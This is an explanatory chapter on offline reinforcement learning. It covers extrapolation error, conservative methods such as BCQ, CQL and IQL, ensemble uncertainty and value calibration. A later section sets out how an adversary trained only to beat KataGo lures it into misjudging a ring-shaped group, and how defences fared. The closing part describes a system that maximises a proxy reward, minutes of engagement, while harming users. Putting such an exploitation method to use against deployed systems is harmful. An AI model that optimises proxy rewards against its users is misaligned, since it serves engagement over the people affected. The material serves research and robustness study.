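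In live training, sending one message to a saturated user would produce a reward of 5 minutes. The target would then be 5 + 0.8 × 60 = 53, which would start to lower the estimate from 60.

### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error*, which is value error on actions or situations that the training data do not cover. They defined it by constructing an imaginary environment from the log. In that environment, each next state is as likely as it was in the log. An unrecorded action ends the episode and pays whatever value the table held for it before training. If Q is a policy's true value and Q_B its value in the imaginary environment, the extrapolation error is

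$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q_B(s,a)$$

A negative number means that the learned value is too high. The error obeys an equation much like Bellman's:

$$\epsilon(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'|s,a)-p_B(s'|s,a)\big]\Big(r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q_B(s',a')\Big)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,\epsilon(s',a')$$

Here p is the true probability of each next state and p_B is its frequency in the log. The first part is the error from wrong frequencies at this step, and the second is the error carried back from later steps. Suppose the policy always sends a message and the table's entry for sending to a saturated user starts at 60. The true value is 25, so the error there is −35. For a rested user, the log has the correct frequencies for what follows a message, so the first part is zero and the second is 0.8 × −35 = −28. This equals the true value of 38 minus the learned value of 66.

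The error is zero for every possible reward only if the outcome frequencies in the log match the true probabilities for each action the policy takes in each situation it reaches. In a deterministic environment, one record of each such action in each situation is enough. In an environment with random outcomes, it may take infinitely many. Neural networks add another source of error because training gives most weight to situations that are common in the log, which the new policy may seldom meet. Reweighting the records can't correct the estimate for an action that the log doesn't contain.

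Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Frictional Q-Learning* that the known bound on extrapolation error grows with 1/(1 − γ)². This term is 25 at the app's discount factor of 0.8 and 10,000 at 0.99. The actual error can be smaller than the bound, but the bound gives little reassurance about tasks with long horizons.

Fujimoto and colleagues also showed that the problem can arise even with good data. They trained two agents to control a simulated hopping robot, using the same algorithm and the same stream of records. One agent generated the records by acting, while the other only learned from them and did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent was trained on a million steps of expert control. It soon began to prefer actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

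### Values that peak at the edge

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examined which actions value networks overrate. The researchers trained each network only on recorded actions from D4RL, a standard public collection of datasets from simulated robots, then searched for the action with the highest predicted value in each state. The table gives the average size of these actions, where 1 is the largest the robot allows.

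| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions | Same, with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, largest maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An action here is a list of numbers, one per motor, and its size reaches 1 only when every motor is at its limit. The networks therefore gave their highest values to actions that push nearly every motor to its limit. This happens because networks built from the common ReLU unit (which outputs zero for negative inputs) become nearly linear outside the range of their data. If values are rising where the data end, they keep rising until the edge of the allowed range. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and limits how large its outputs can get, barely changed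 the result.

Full motor power is sometimes the right action, so the table alone doesn't prove that these choices were bad. But the same pattern appears in four quite different datasets, as it would if linear extrapolation were producing it.

The paper's remedy, PARS, trains the network to give the lowest possible value to impossible actions, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed limits. This makes values fall as actions move away from the data, without directly penalising unrecorded actions that lie between recorded ones. PARS also multiplies the rewards by a large constant and uses layer normalisation, which together help the network tell recorded actions from distant ones.

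### Staying near the recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' own remedy was to restrict the choice of actions. With a table, the change to Q-learning is small:

$$\text{target} = r+\gamma\max_{a'\,\text{recorded in}\,s'}Q(s',a')$$

In the app's log, waiting is the only action recorded for a saturated user, so the target for sending to a rested user is 18 + 0.8 × 40 = 50, which is correct. If the environment is deterministic and the log contains complete episodes, this method does at least as well as the policy that produced the log, starting from any logged state.

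A robot's motor settings vary continuously, so it will almost never encounter exactly the same state and action twice. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) therefore uses a second network that learns to imitate the recorded actions. In each state, this network generates n candidate actions, a third network adjusts each by at most Φ, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ only imitates the recorded actions if there is one candidate and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning if candidates are unlimited and adjustments can span the whole range of actions. Its training targets also give more weight to the lower of two Q-networks' estimates, which favours actions that lead to familiar states.

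BCQ was the only method in the original tests to match or beat the recorded policy on every task, although plain imitation did better on expert data. Kim and Lee's 2026 method, which builds on BCQ, trains the imitating network to generate actions along directions in which the recorded actions vary and to avoid perpendicular directions.

TD3+BC, a simpler related method, trains a policy to choose actions with high Q-values and penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. It doesn't generate candidate actions. PARS builds on TD3+BC.

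### Lowering the other values

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the choice of actions free and changed the values. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, minimises this loss:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]}_{\text{fit the targets}}+\alpha\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{lower the policy's actions}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{raise recorded actions}}\Big)$$

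D is the log, π is the current policy, and y is the usual bootstrapped target, with the next action taken from π. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second raises the loss when the policy's preferred actions have high values, so training lowers those values. The third leads training to raise the values of recorded actions. If the policy chooses actions exactly as often as they appear in the log, the last two terms cancel. The setting α, which again is not the step size, controls how strongly these two terms affect training.

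With a table, one can solve for the result. Write π_β(a|s) for an action's share of the log in state s. Then

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

Suppose that in a different log, the app sends to saturated users 10% of the time and waits 90% of the time. The target for sending is 45, the target for waiting is 40, and the current policy always sends. With α = 1, the value of sending drops by 10 − 1 = 9, to 36, while the value of waiting rises to 41. If sending is really worth 37, the penalty has turned an overestimate of 8 into an underestimate of 1. An action with no records has no target to offset the penalty, so in a table its value would fall without limit. The proofs therefore assume that every action has some chance of appearing in the log.

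The usual version replaces the second term with log Σ exp Q(s,a), a smooth approximation of the maximum over all actions. This term penalises any action with a high value, whether or not the current policy takes it.

Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with actual returns on three datasets from the hopping robot. CQL's estimates were 7 to 43 points too low. Taking the lower of two networks' estimates, a standard guard against overestimation in live training, gave values 3.7 million to 26 trillion too high. With 20 networks, the smallest overestimate was still about 2,500.

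A cautious estimate doesn't guarantee a better policy. On a mixture of mediocre and expert data for the same robot, CQL scored 111.0 and plain imitation scored 111.9 (100 is about expert level). CQL's big gains came on data that mixed good and bad behaviour in ways imitation can't separate. With random and expert data for a two-legged walker, CQL scored 91.1 and imitation scored 0.7.

### Leaving unrecorded actions out

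Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, never computes a value for an unrecorded action during training. Kostrikov and colleagues introduced a separate state value V and trained it with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)|\;u^2\,\big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, recorded actions valued above V have a weight of 0.9 and those valued below it have a weight of 0.1, so V moves towards the better actions. At τ = 0.5, V is the plain average of the recorded values, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest of them. Rawat describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and being misled by noise in a limited sample.

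With a rested user, for example, sending is worth 50 and waiting is worth 40. If the log contains both equally often, V is 45 at τ = 0.5, 47 at 0.7 and 49 at 0.9. If only a tenth of the log is records of sending, V is 42.1 at τ = 0.7 and 45 at 0.9. A good action therefore has less influence on the learned values when it is rare in the log.

The method then trains Q towards r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error. Fitting V and Q separately lets V favour good actions while Q averages over chance outcomes, which prevents the method from overvaluing an action because of a lucky outcome. Finally, the method trains the policy to imitate the logged actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)), where a larger β favours high-valued actions more strongly.

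*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* compares average D4RL scores for these methods:

| Method | Mazes | Robot hand | Moving robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 20.5 | 64.7 | 58.2 |
| CQL | 40.8 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| IQL | 50.7 | 69.3 | 59.9 |
| PARS | 81.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |

PARS has its largest advantage in the mazes, where an agent must combine parts of several poor routes. In one of the largest mazes, scaling the rewards as PARS does raised IQL's score from 13.3 to 36.6. Penalising impossible actions as well made almost no difference (37.3), as expected, because IQL never evaluates such actions. PARS itself scored 66.4 in that maze.

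### What the caution costs

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that BCQ and IQL amount to giving every unrecorded action the lowest possible reward. If the app's log came from a policy that always sent, it would contain no examples of waiting, so both methods would keep sending. That would yield a return of 38, compared with 50 for alternating between sending and waiting.

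They can also miss an action that lies between two recorded ones. If some doctors gave 10 milligrams and others gave 30, and 20 would be best, a policy that faithfully imitates the better recorded doses will almost never choose 20. TD3+BC and PARS can reach such an action, but they must rely on an estimate that no patient's record supports.

The theoretical case for pessimism is still strong. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the standard guarantees without pessimism require a log that covers every policy under consideration, while with pessimism the log only has to cover the policy one hopes to match. However, a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if the true value there is high, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. How much a system can improve on past practice therefore depends on how varied that practice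 was. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing offline methods, trained on data from a single policy, failed to outperform that policy.

CQL allows a compromise, and its cost can be calculated in the app. Kumar and colleagues proved that CQL in effect maximises the return estimated from the log, minus α times a penalty for departing from the log's mix of actions. In the earlier example, the log sends to 10% of saturated users, and the estimates are 45 for sending and 40 for waiting. Treating this as a single decision gives the following:

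| α | How often the policy sends | Average loss if sending is worth 45 | Average loss if sending is worth 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 32.5% | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.3 | 0.4 |

Losses are measured in minutes relative to always taking the better action. The best α depends on whether the estimate of 45 is right, which the engineers don't know. They also can't pick the α with the highest predicted return, because a larger α lowers the prediction by design.

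Keeping a policy close to past practice is also unhelpful when that practice was poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random data and found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose.

### Setting the strength without live trials

Researchers have often avoided the problem by testing many settings in the simulator and reporting the best. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews this practice, including the evaluations that papers left unreported and the risk of deploying a policy of unknown quality in the real world. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) calls separate tuning for each dataset potentially too optimistic for practical use, and instead fixes one group of settings for each family of tasks. Its IQL-style critics still use τ =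 0.7 for moving robots and 0.9 for mazes, and a hospital has no benchmark family to tell it which value to use. The PARS scores above also come from tuning over about ten groups of settings, so they show how the method performs after a search that a hospital couldn't run on patients.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to choose settings from the log alone. Its predictive score had a statistically significant strong correlation with true performance on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. This is useful progress, but an engineer with a single log can't tell whether the score is reliable for their task.

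Another approach is to make performance less sensitive to the penalty weight α. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that CQL is highly sensitive to α and often too pessimistic. Their version replaces the one-step target with an average of targets that follow the recorded episode for one step, two steps and so on. It therefore learns the value of a mixed policy that acts as in the log with probability λ and as the new policy otherwise. Because this mixed policy already stays close to the log, a mild penalty is enough, and performance stayed stable over a wide range of α.

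Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the caution when choosing the next action. Before computing a target, they shift that action slightly towards actions whose values from two critics have a high average and differ little. They used the same pessimism setting in every test and gradually reduced the shift to zero during training. The shift improved both existing methods they tested it on but, like Soffair and Katz's penalty, it misses errors that the critics share.

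### When live training follows

How much caution is too much depends on whether a system trained on a log will keep learning in use. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that pessimism suits high-stakes systems that will not change after release, but argues that when learning continues, too much pessimism may suppress behaviour the agent needs in order to improve.

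In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in a language model. They trained it offline at three levels of conservatism, then continued training against a learned reward while measuring its true accuracy on mathematics problems. The more conservative the first stage, the more the later training raised the learned reward without a matching gain in accuracy. This is limited evidence about value-based controllers, because the model was not one and three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

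Robot control provides more direct evidence. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) found that agents trained with common offline methods often get worse as soon as live training begins. In two environments, this happened even when the datasets were large enough to learn an optimal policy. They also averaged the network parameters from before and after live training in varying proportions, and the averaged networks often performed worse than either original. This suggests that live training has to pass through poor policies to reach better ones, although real training doesn't follow a straight line between the two sets of parameters.

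This method trains the value function so that values rise as actions get closer to those common in successful recorded episodes. On all six test tasks, the trained agents then moved to live training without the initial drop in performance. On four of them, the total shortfall from optimal performance during live training was 34% to 58% smaller than with the best alternative.

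## What a learned value says about its own certainty

After offline training on a log with no messages to saturated users, the notification app had learned a value of 60 for messaging such a user and 52.8 for waiting. The 60 looks the same as a value supported by a million records, because a Q-value is a single number that predicts return. It does not show how much data supports that prediction or how wrong it might be.

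A wide gap between two actions doesn't provide that information either. Sending leads by 7.2 minutes here, although waiting is really the better action by 3. Engineers sometimes convert Q-values into shares that add up to 100% with a function called *softmax*. For two actions it is

$$p(\text{send})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(\text{send})-Q(\text{wait}))/T}}$$

where T is a temperature that the engineers choose. With T = 1, the gap of 7.2 gives sending a share of 99.9%, which is easy to mistake for the probability that sending is right. But if the company had recorded its rewards in hours, the gap would be 0.12 and the share 53%, with the same data and the same decision. Softmax is a reasonable way to make an agent try lower-valued actions now and then, and its output is the share of the time that the agent will pick each action. The S-shaped function in Facebook's notification system has the same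 limitation.

### Chance and lack of data

Suppose the app serves two groups of users and predicts that a message will earn 18 minutes in a single evening from a user in either group. The first group is established users, for whom the company has records of 10,000 evenings. Half of the messages to them earned 36 minutes and half earned nothing. The second group lives in a country where the app has just launched, so the company has no records for them. These users all react alike, and the engineers think it equally likely that every message will earn 8 minutes or that every message will earn 28.

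For established users, the result of one message has a standard deviation of 18 minutes. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from chance in the environment, so more data would not reduce it. The average is already known to within about 0.18 minutes (18 divided by the square root of 10,000). In the new country the standard deviation is 10 minutes, and all of it is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data. Sending a single message there would remove it.

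The difference matters a lot when a system makes many decisions. Over 1,000 messages to established users, good and bad luck mostly cancel, and the average will almost certainly be between 16 and 20 minutes. In the new country, 1,000 messages will average either 8 or 28 minutes.

Some systems predict a whole distribution of returns instead of one average. A network of this kind trained on the established users would learn two peaks, at 0 and 36 minutes, which is useful to anyone concerned about bad evenings. But the network learns the spread of outcomes in its records, so it captures only aleatoric uncertainty. For the new country it would probably output the same two peaks, although no message there will earn 0 or 36 minutes. Even if it output peaks at 8 and 28, nobody could tell from them whether half of the messages would earn 8 minutes or whether there was an even chance that all of them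 would.

A learned value is also uncertain when data about later steps is lacking. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about the immediate reward or next state from uncertainty about the value, which includes everything the policy may encounter afterwards. If the app sends a message every evening, 0.8 times the uncertainty about messaging a saturated user carries back to the value of the message before it.

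### What an ensemble measures

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks on the same task, called an *ensemble*, and measure how much their predictions differ. The networks start from different random weights and all train on the log. Training pushes them towards similar predictions where the log has many records, but where there are no records, the differences from their starting weights remain uncorrected.

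If each member i predicts both a mean return μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here n is the number of members and μ̄ is the average of their means. Four members might give these figures for the two groups of users:

| | Established users | New country |
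|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 17.9, 18.0, 18.0, 18.1 | 10, 16, 20, 26 |
| Average predicted variance | 324 | 324 |
| Variance of the means | 0.005 | 34 |
| Total standard deviation | 18.0 | 18.9 |

The total variance is nearly the same for both groups because most of it comes from chance. Only the variance of the means shows that one prediction is based on 10,000 records and the other on none. Ordinary Q-networks don't predict a variance, so an ensemble of them gives only the variance of the means. Operators can use it as an alarm, and a cooling controller discussed later uses it to penalize uncertain settings.

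Zanger and colleagues describe ensemble disagreement as a reliable standard that correlates well with true errors in practice. But a small ensemble measures disagreement only roughly. With five members and normally distributed predictions, the measured standard deviation is typically off by about a third, and each extra member requires another round of training.

Their own method replaces the ensemble with one trained network, u, and one fixed network with random weights, g. It invents a reward for which g is the correct value function:

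$$r_g=g(s,a)-\gamma\,g(s',a')$$

The trained network u learns from this reward by bootstrapping, and its squared distance from g then measures how well the log determines a value. Suppose the policy sends one message to a rested user and a second once the user is saturated, and g is 3 for the first and −5 for the second. The invented reward for the first message is 3 − 0.8 × (−5) = 7. The log has no second message, so u keeps its random starting value there, say 2. Training moves u for the first message to 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 8.6, which is 5.6 away from g even though the training loss is zero. That distance is 0.8 times the distance at the second message, which is 7. If the policy instead waits when a user is saturated, the log covers both steps and u matches g exactly.

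Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, this squared distance equals the variance of an ensemble. In grid-world tasks where an agent had to turn down jobs it could not do, the method matched large ensembles with far less computation. The equality also means the method misses the same errors as an ensemble.

### When the members agree and are all wrong

The members' average squared error splits in a similar way. If Q is the true value, then

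$$\frac1n\sum_i(\mu_i-Q)^2=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{(\bar\mu-Q)^2}_{\text{shared error}}$$

An operator can compute an ensemble's disagreement from its predictions, but needs the true value to compute the shared error. If five members predict 59, 60, 60, 60 and 61 and the true value is 25, the disagreement is 0.4 and the shared error is 1,225.

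One reason ensemble members can agree despite real uncertainty is that they share data. If every member fits the same 100 evenings exactly, they all predict the same sample average, even though that average has a standard error of 1.8 minutes. Training each member on its own random resample of the log makes their predictions vary to reflect this sampling error. Resampling can't help if the whole log comes from winter and the app now runs in summer.

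The ensemble members usually share an architecture too. If they are all ReLU networks and values rise toward the edge of the data, most will extend that rise beyond it. They may disagree about how steep the rise is but still all overrate the same extreme action.

The third cause is a shared training target. Suppose sending to a saturated user is an unrecorded action, whose value three members extrapolate as 38, 44 and 50, and all three value waiting at 40. Their separate targets for sending to a rested user, which is a recorded action, are then 50, 53.2 and 58, so their estimates for that action will differ too. If the engineers instead train all three towards the average target, every member will estimate 53.7, which is 3.7 too high.

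### How reliable epistemic value functions are

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) studies where uncertainty estimates fail. In a simple curve-fitting test with data in separate clusters, an ensemble of ten networks showed almost no uncertainty in the gaps between the clusters, where there was no data.

A common refinement adds a fixed random function to each ensemble member and trains the rest of the network so that the sum fits the data. Training cancels the random function where there is data and should leave it intact elsewhere. But uncertainty vanished in the gaps here too, because random functions from ordinary ReLU networks are nearly straight lines, and data on both sides of a gap largely determine a straight line in between.

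Diaz-Bone and colleagues built the random functions from cosine waves instead, and uncertainty grew with distance from the data. How fast it grows depends on a length scale ℓ, because the functions' values at two points a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/2ℓ²). One exact record at distance d leaves 22% of the original variance if ℓ is twice d, and 98% if ℓ is half d. How certain the system appears in a gap in the data therefore depends on how smooth the engineers assumed the true values to be.

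Bootstrapping caused another problem because the random function appears in both the value and its target. Training therefore treats the difference, γg(s′,a′) − g(s,a), as extra reward, and this noise spreads through later updates. Training separate parts of the network on the reward and on the uncertainty reduced the problem. In a cart-pole test, estimated uncertainty then tracked actual value error more closely and better identified unfamiliar states. The networks also gradually lost their ability to adapt as exploration went on, but periodic partial resets to random weights prevented this.

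With all the remedies combined, the method explored at least as much as every rival in three tasks without rewards and earned the highest return in two robot tasks, averaged over five runs. This is good evidence that the uncertainty estimates guide exploration well, but weaker evidence that they would serve a deployed controller, because an explorer that mistakes a familiar place for an unfamiliar one only loses some time. Diaz-Bone and colleagues do not guarantee that the size of the estimated uncertainty is right, and they warn that simple smoothness assumptions may not suit higher-dimensional problems.

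### Calibration of values

*Calibration* is agreement, on average, between predicted values and the returns that follow. If the network predicts 50 minutes for each of a thousand evenings and the returns average 50, its predictions of 50 are calibrated.

This comparison needs complete returns under the policy in question, which old logs often lack. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a version that needs only single steps. A value function v is *Bellman calibrated* if

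$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,R+\gamma\,v(S')\;\big|\;v(S)=v(s)\,\big]$$

Across all states with the same predicted value, the average of the reward plus the discounted next prediction must equal that value. When the log comes from another policy, the calculation reweights the records, and it becomes unreliable if the log has few of the actions that the new policy takes.

The true value function always passes this test, but so do some inaccurate estimates. Under the alternating policy, a rested user is worth 50 minutes and a saturated one 40, and each state occurs on half of the evenings. A network that outputs 45 for both states is perfectly Bellman calibrated, because the average reward is 9 and 9 + 0.8 × 45 = 45. Its output is still wrong by 5 minutes every evening.

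The test can also make a large error look small. If every value is 100 too high, the excess in the target is only γ times 100. At a discount factor of 0.99, the gap between prediction and target is therefore 1. van der Laan and Kallus proved a bound that accounts for both weaknesses:

$$\text{value error}\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{calibration error}+\text{refinement error}\big)$$

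All errors are root-mean-square averages. The refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible correction using only the network's output. C is 1 if following the policy leaves the mix of states in the data unchanged, and grows if the policy drifts towards states that are rare in the data. For the network that always outputs 45, the calibration error is 0 and the refinement error is 5, so the bound is 25, while the actual error is 5.

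One can repair poor calibration without changing the network by sorting its predictions into bins, replacing each prediction with the average target in its bin, and repeating with the new values. This works best when the network ranks states well but has the wrong scale. In one simulation, the reward changed after training to 2 plus 1.5 times its old value, and a correction fitted to only 100 recent records cut the squared error against the true values by 37%. In another, where the network's values were distorted in a less regular way, binning cut the calibration error by 46% on average, but the squared value error did not fall in 23% of the runs.

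van der Laan and Kallus also tried this on logs from the simulated hopping robot, known as Hopper. They trained Q-networks on 60% of a log, fitted the corrections on 20% and tested them on the rest, for eleven policies and 20 random splits. The table gives errors relative to the uncorrected network, which counts as 1:

| Correction | Bellman calibration error | Squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
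| Plain bins | 0.874 | 1.064 |
| Bins taken from an order-preserving fit | 0.787 | 1.002 |

The squared Bellman error compares each Q-value with its own target, without averaging over a group first. Plain bins improved calibration by 13% but made the squared Bellman error 6% worse. A likely reason is that a bin gives the same value to cases with different true values, as does the network that always outputs 45.

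Both columns compare the network with targets that contain its own estimates, so neither strictly measures value error. The closest check compared each policy's predicted return with its official return. With the bins from the order-preserving fit, the error in predicted return was 0.978 times the original, which is practically no change. Two simpler corrections sometimes made even the Bellman measures worse. The gains were much larger for networks trained for 100 updates than for those trained for 1,000, so recalibration seems to help most when the values are still crude.

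Good average calibration can also hide large errors in rare states. Suppose a network predicts 50 on each of 1,000 evenings. The true value is 50.5 on 990 of them and 0.5 on the other 10. The true values average exactly 50, but ten predictions are too high by 49.5. A typical user may never encounter one of those ten evenings, but someone who knew how to cause them could make the network fail every time.

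### A Go program that was 99% sure

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a look-ahead search uses both. The number of *visits* per move measures how much it searches. KataGo is a relatively clean test of a learned value. Winning is exactly what the players want, so there is no reward gap, and the network learns its values from the results of finished games, so errors in those values can't come from bootstrapping.

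In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by leading it to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save the group.

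| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo's usual strength | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Top-100 European player | 100% |
| 4,096 | Superhuman | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Far beyond any human | 82% |
| 10 million | Far beyond any human | 72% |

The last two rows are based on 50 games each, so the true value of the 72% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps, but 10 million visits can take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Even with a billion visits on positions from five lost games, KataGo still missed the correct move.

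KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game, then dropped to near-certain defeat, often just one move before the capture. In some games the prediction swung back and forth first. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, follows one such game, in which KataGo used 4,096 visits and lost its group at move 273:

| Move | KataGo's predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|
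| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Below 1% |
| 254 | Above 99% |
| 266 | Below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Below 1% |

If KataGo's predicted 99% chance of winning were calibrated for these games, it would lose about one in a hundred, but at this level of search it lost 97. In another game on the same page, the last chance to save the group passed at move 189, and even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. The adversary's network, which had trained on many such positions, made less extreme predictions that changed more slowly. This suggests that such positions can be judged and that KataGo lacked the relevant training.

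### Other programs and later defences

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but without any changes it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned the strategy by studying its games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked program on a public Go server. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, reports that Sai, Golaxy and FineArt are also vulnerable.

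An ensemble of these programs might well have agreed that the ring was safe, even though different teams built them. The programs did share a type of network, the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested whether this caused the weakness by training a Go program that used a transformer instead. It reached roughly the level of top human players and had the same weakness, so the cause may lie in training by self-play or in deep learning more generally.

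A hand-written rule had been enough to stop an earlier adversary, which won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. The ring was much harder to fix. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained such groups. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new ones. They also tried a stronger defence, nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo trained against it. The new adversaries had these results when the defender used 65,536 visits per move:

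| Defender | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| The transformer program | 78% |

The first figure comes from *Positional adversarial training*, also on the project's website. With 4,096 visits, the December 2023 network lost 65% of its games to the same adversary. The May 2024 network did worse despite training on more of these positions, but it faced a different adversary. Each percentage depends on how hard someone looked for an attack, so a low percentage doesn't prove that a program is safe.

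The defences did make attacks harder. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that after the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Defending against a known attack took little computation, and in the nine rounds the search for new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that a human would handle in much the same way. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about Go and robustness, argued that the number of possible variations is enormous and that an adversary has little reason to look for another once it finds one that works. KataGo has continued to train since the last of these tests, so the figures don't describe its current version.

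### From an adversary's games to ordinary use

These games prove that a very strong system can be almost certain and wrong in situations that a beginner could judge correctly, but they don't show how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They also knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. If one in 10,000 of the positions that KataGo rates at 99% were really lost, its winning rate across all positions with that rating would be 98.99% instead of 99%, and no ordinary calibration test would detect the difference.

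Part of the gap between KataGo's predictions and the results may also come from the change to a new opponent, not from estimation error. KataGo learned to predict the results of games against copies of itself. In some of these positions, a copy playing the other side might have missed the capture, so the 99% could have been right for that game.

How much this matters for a deployed system depends on who can influence its inputs. A system that runs a building's cooling plant has no opponent, but advertisers, sellers and drivers can profit repeatedly from mistakes in frozen systems that set bids, prices and matches. Keeping the network secret offers limited protection, since Pelrine learned the attack from game records alone.

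Even without an adversary, the optimiser's curse leads an agent to choose overrated actions. But picking the highest estimate is a much weaker search for errors than an adversary's, because it compares only the actions available in the current situation and doesn't learn from past failures.

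## When predicted reward and real outcome part

KataGo's reward matched its goal of winning even when its predictions were wrong, but few deployed systems have such a clear goal. For most, engineers choose a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity such as minutes of use, revenue or survival at 90 days, and hope that it rises and falls with the outcome people want. *Reward misalignment* is the gap between the expected proxy reward and that outcome. It can occur without value error, which is how badly a network predicts the proxy, and value error can occur without it.

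### A correct prediction that recommends harm

Suppose the notification app can send a rested user one of two messages. News from a friend leads to 12 minutes of use, and the user is glad to have spent all 12. A teaser leads to 18 minutes, but the user regrets opening it and ends up 6 minutes worse off than with no message. Either message leaves the user saturated, and the app waits through the next evening.

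For a rested user, the true Q-values are 50 for sending a teaser now and 44 for sending a friend's news now, assuming the app sends teasers from then on. Suppose the network has learned both values exactly. The app sends teasers and earns a return of 50, as predicted. The user's return, calculated the same way in minutes of benefit, is −16.7. If the app had always sent friends' news, its return and the user's would both have been 33.3.

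Comparing predicted with received reward cannot reveal the harm to users, because both measure minutes of use. An ensemble would agree on the predicted 50 minutes of use, the value estimates would be perfectly calibrated, and more data would only confirm them. Someone has to measure the benefit to users separately.

Something similar happened in a live test of Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, and about 0.1% of replies get one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these reactions. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the reaction rate in live use. They then trained new versions to earn high scores from this model as well as from separate models for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts:

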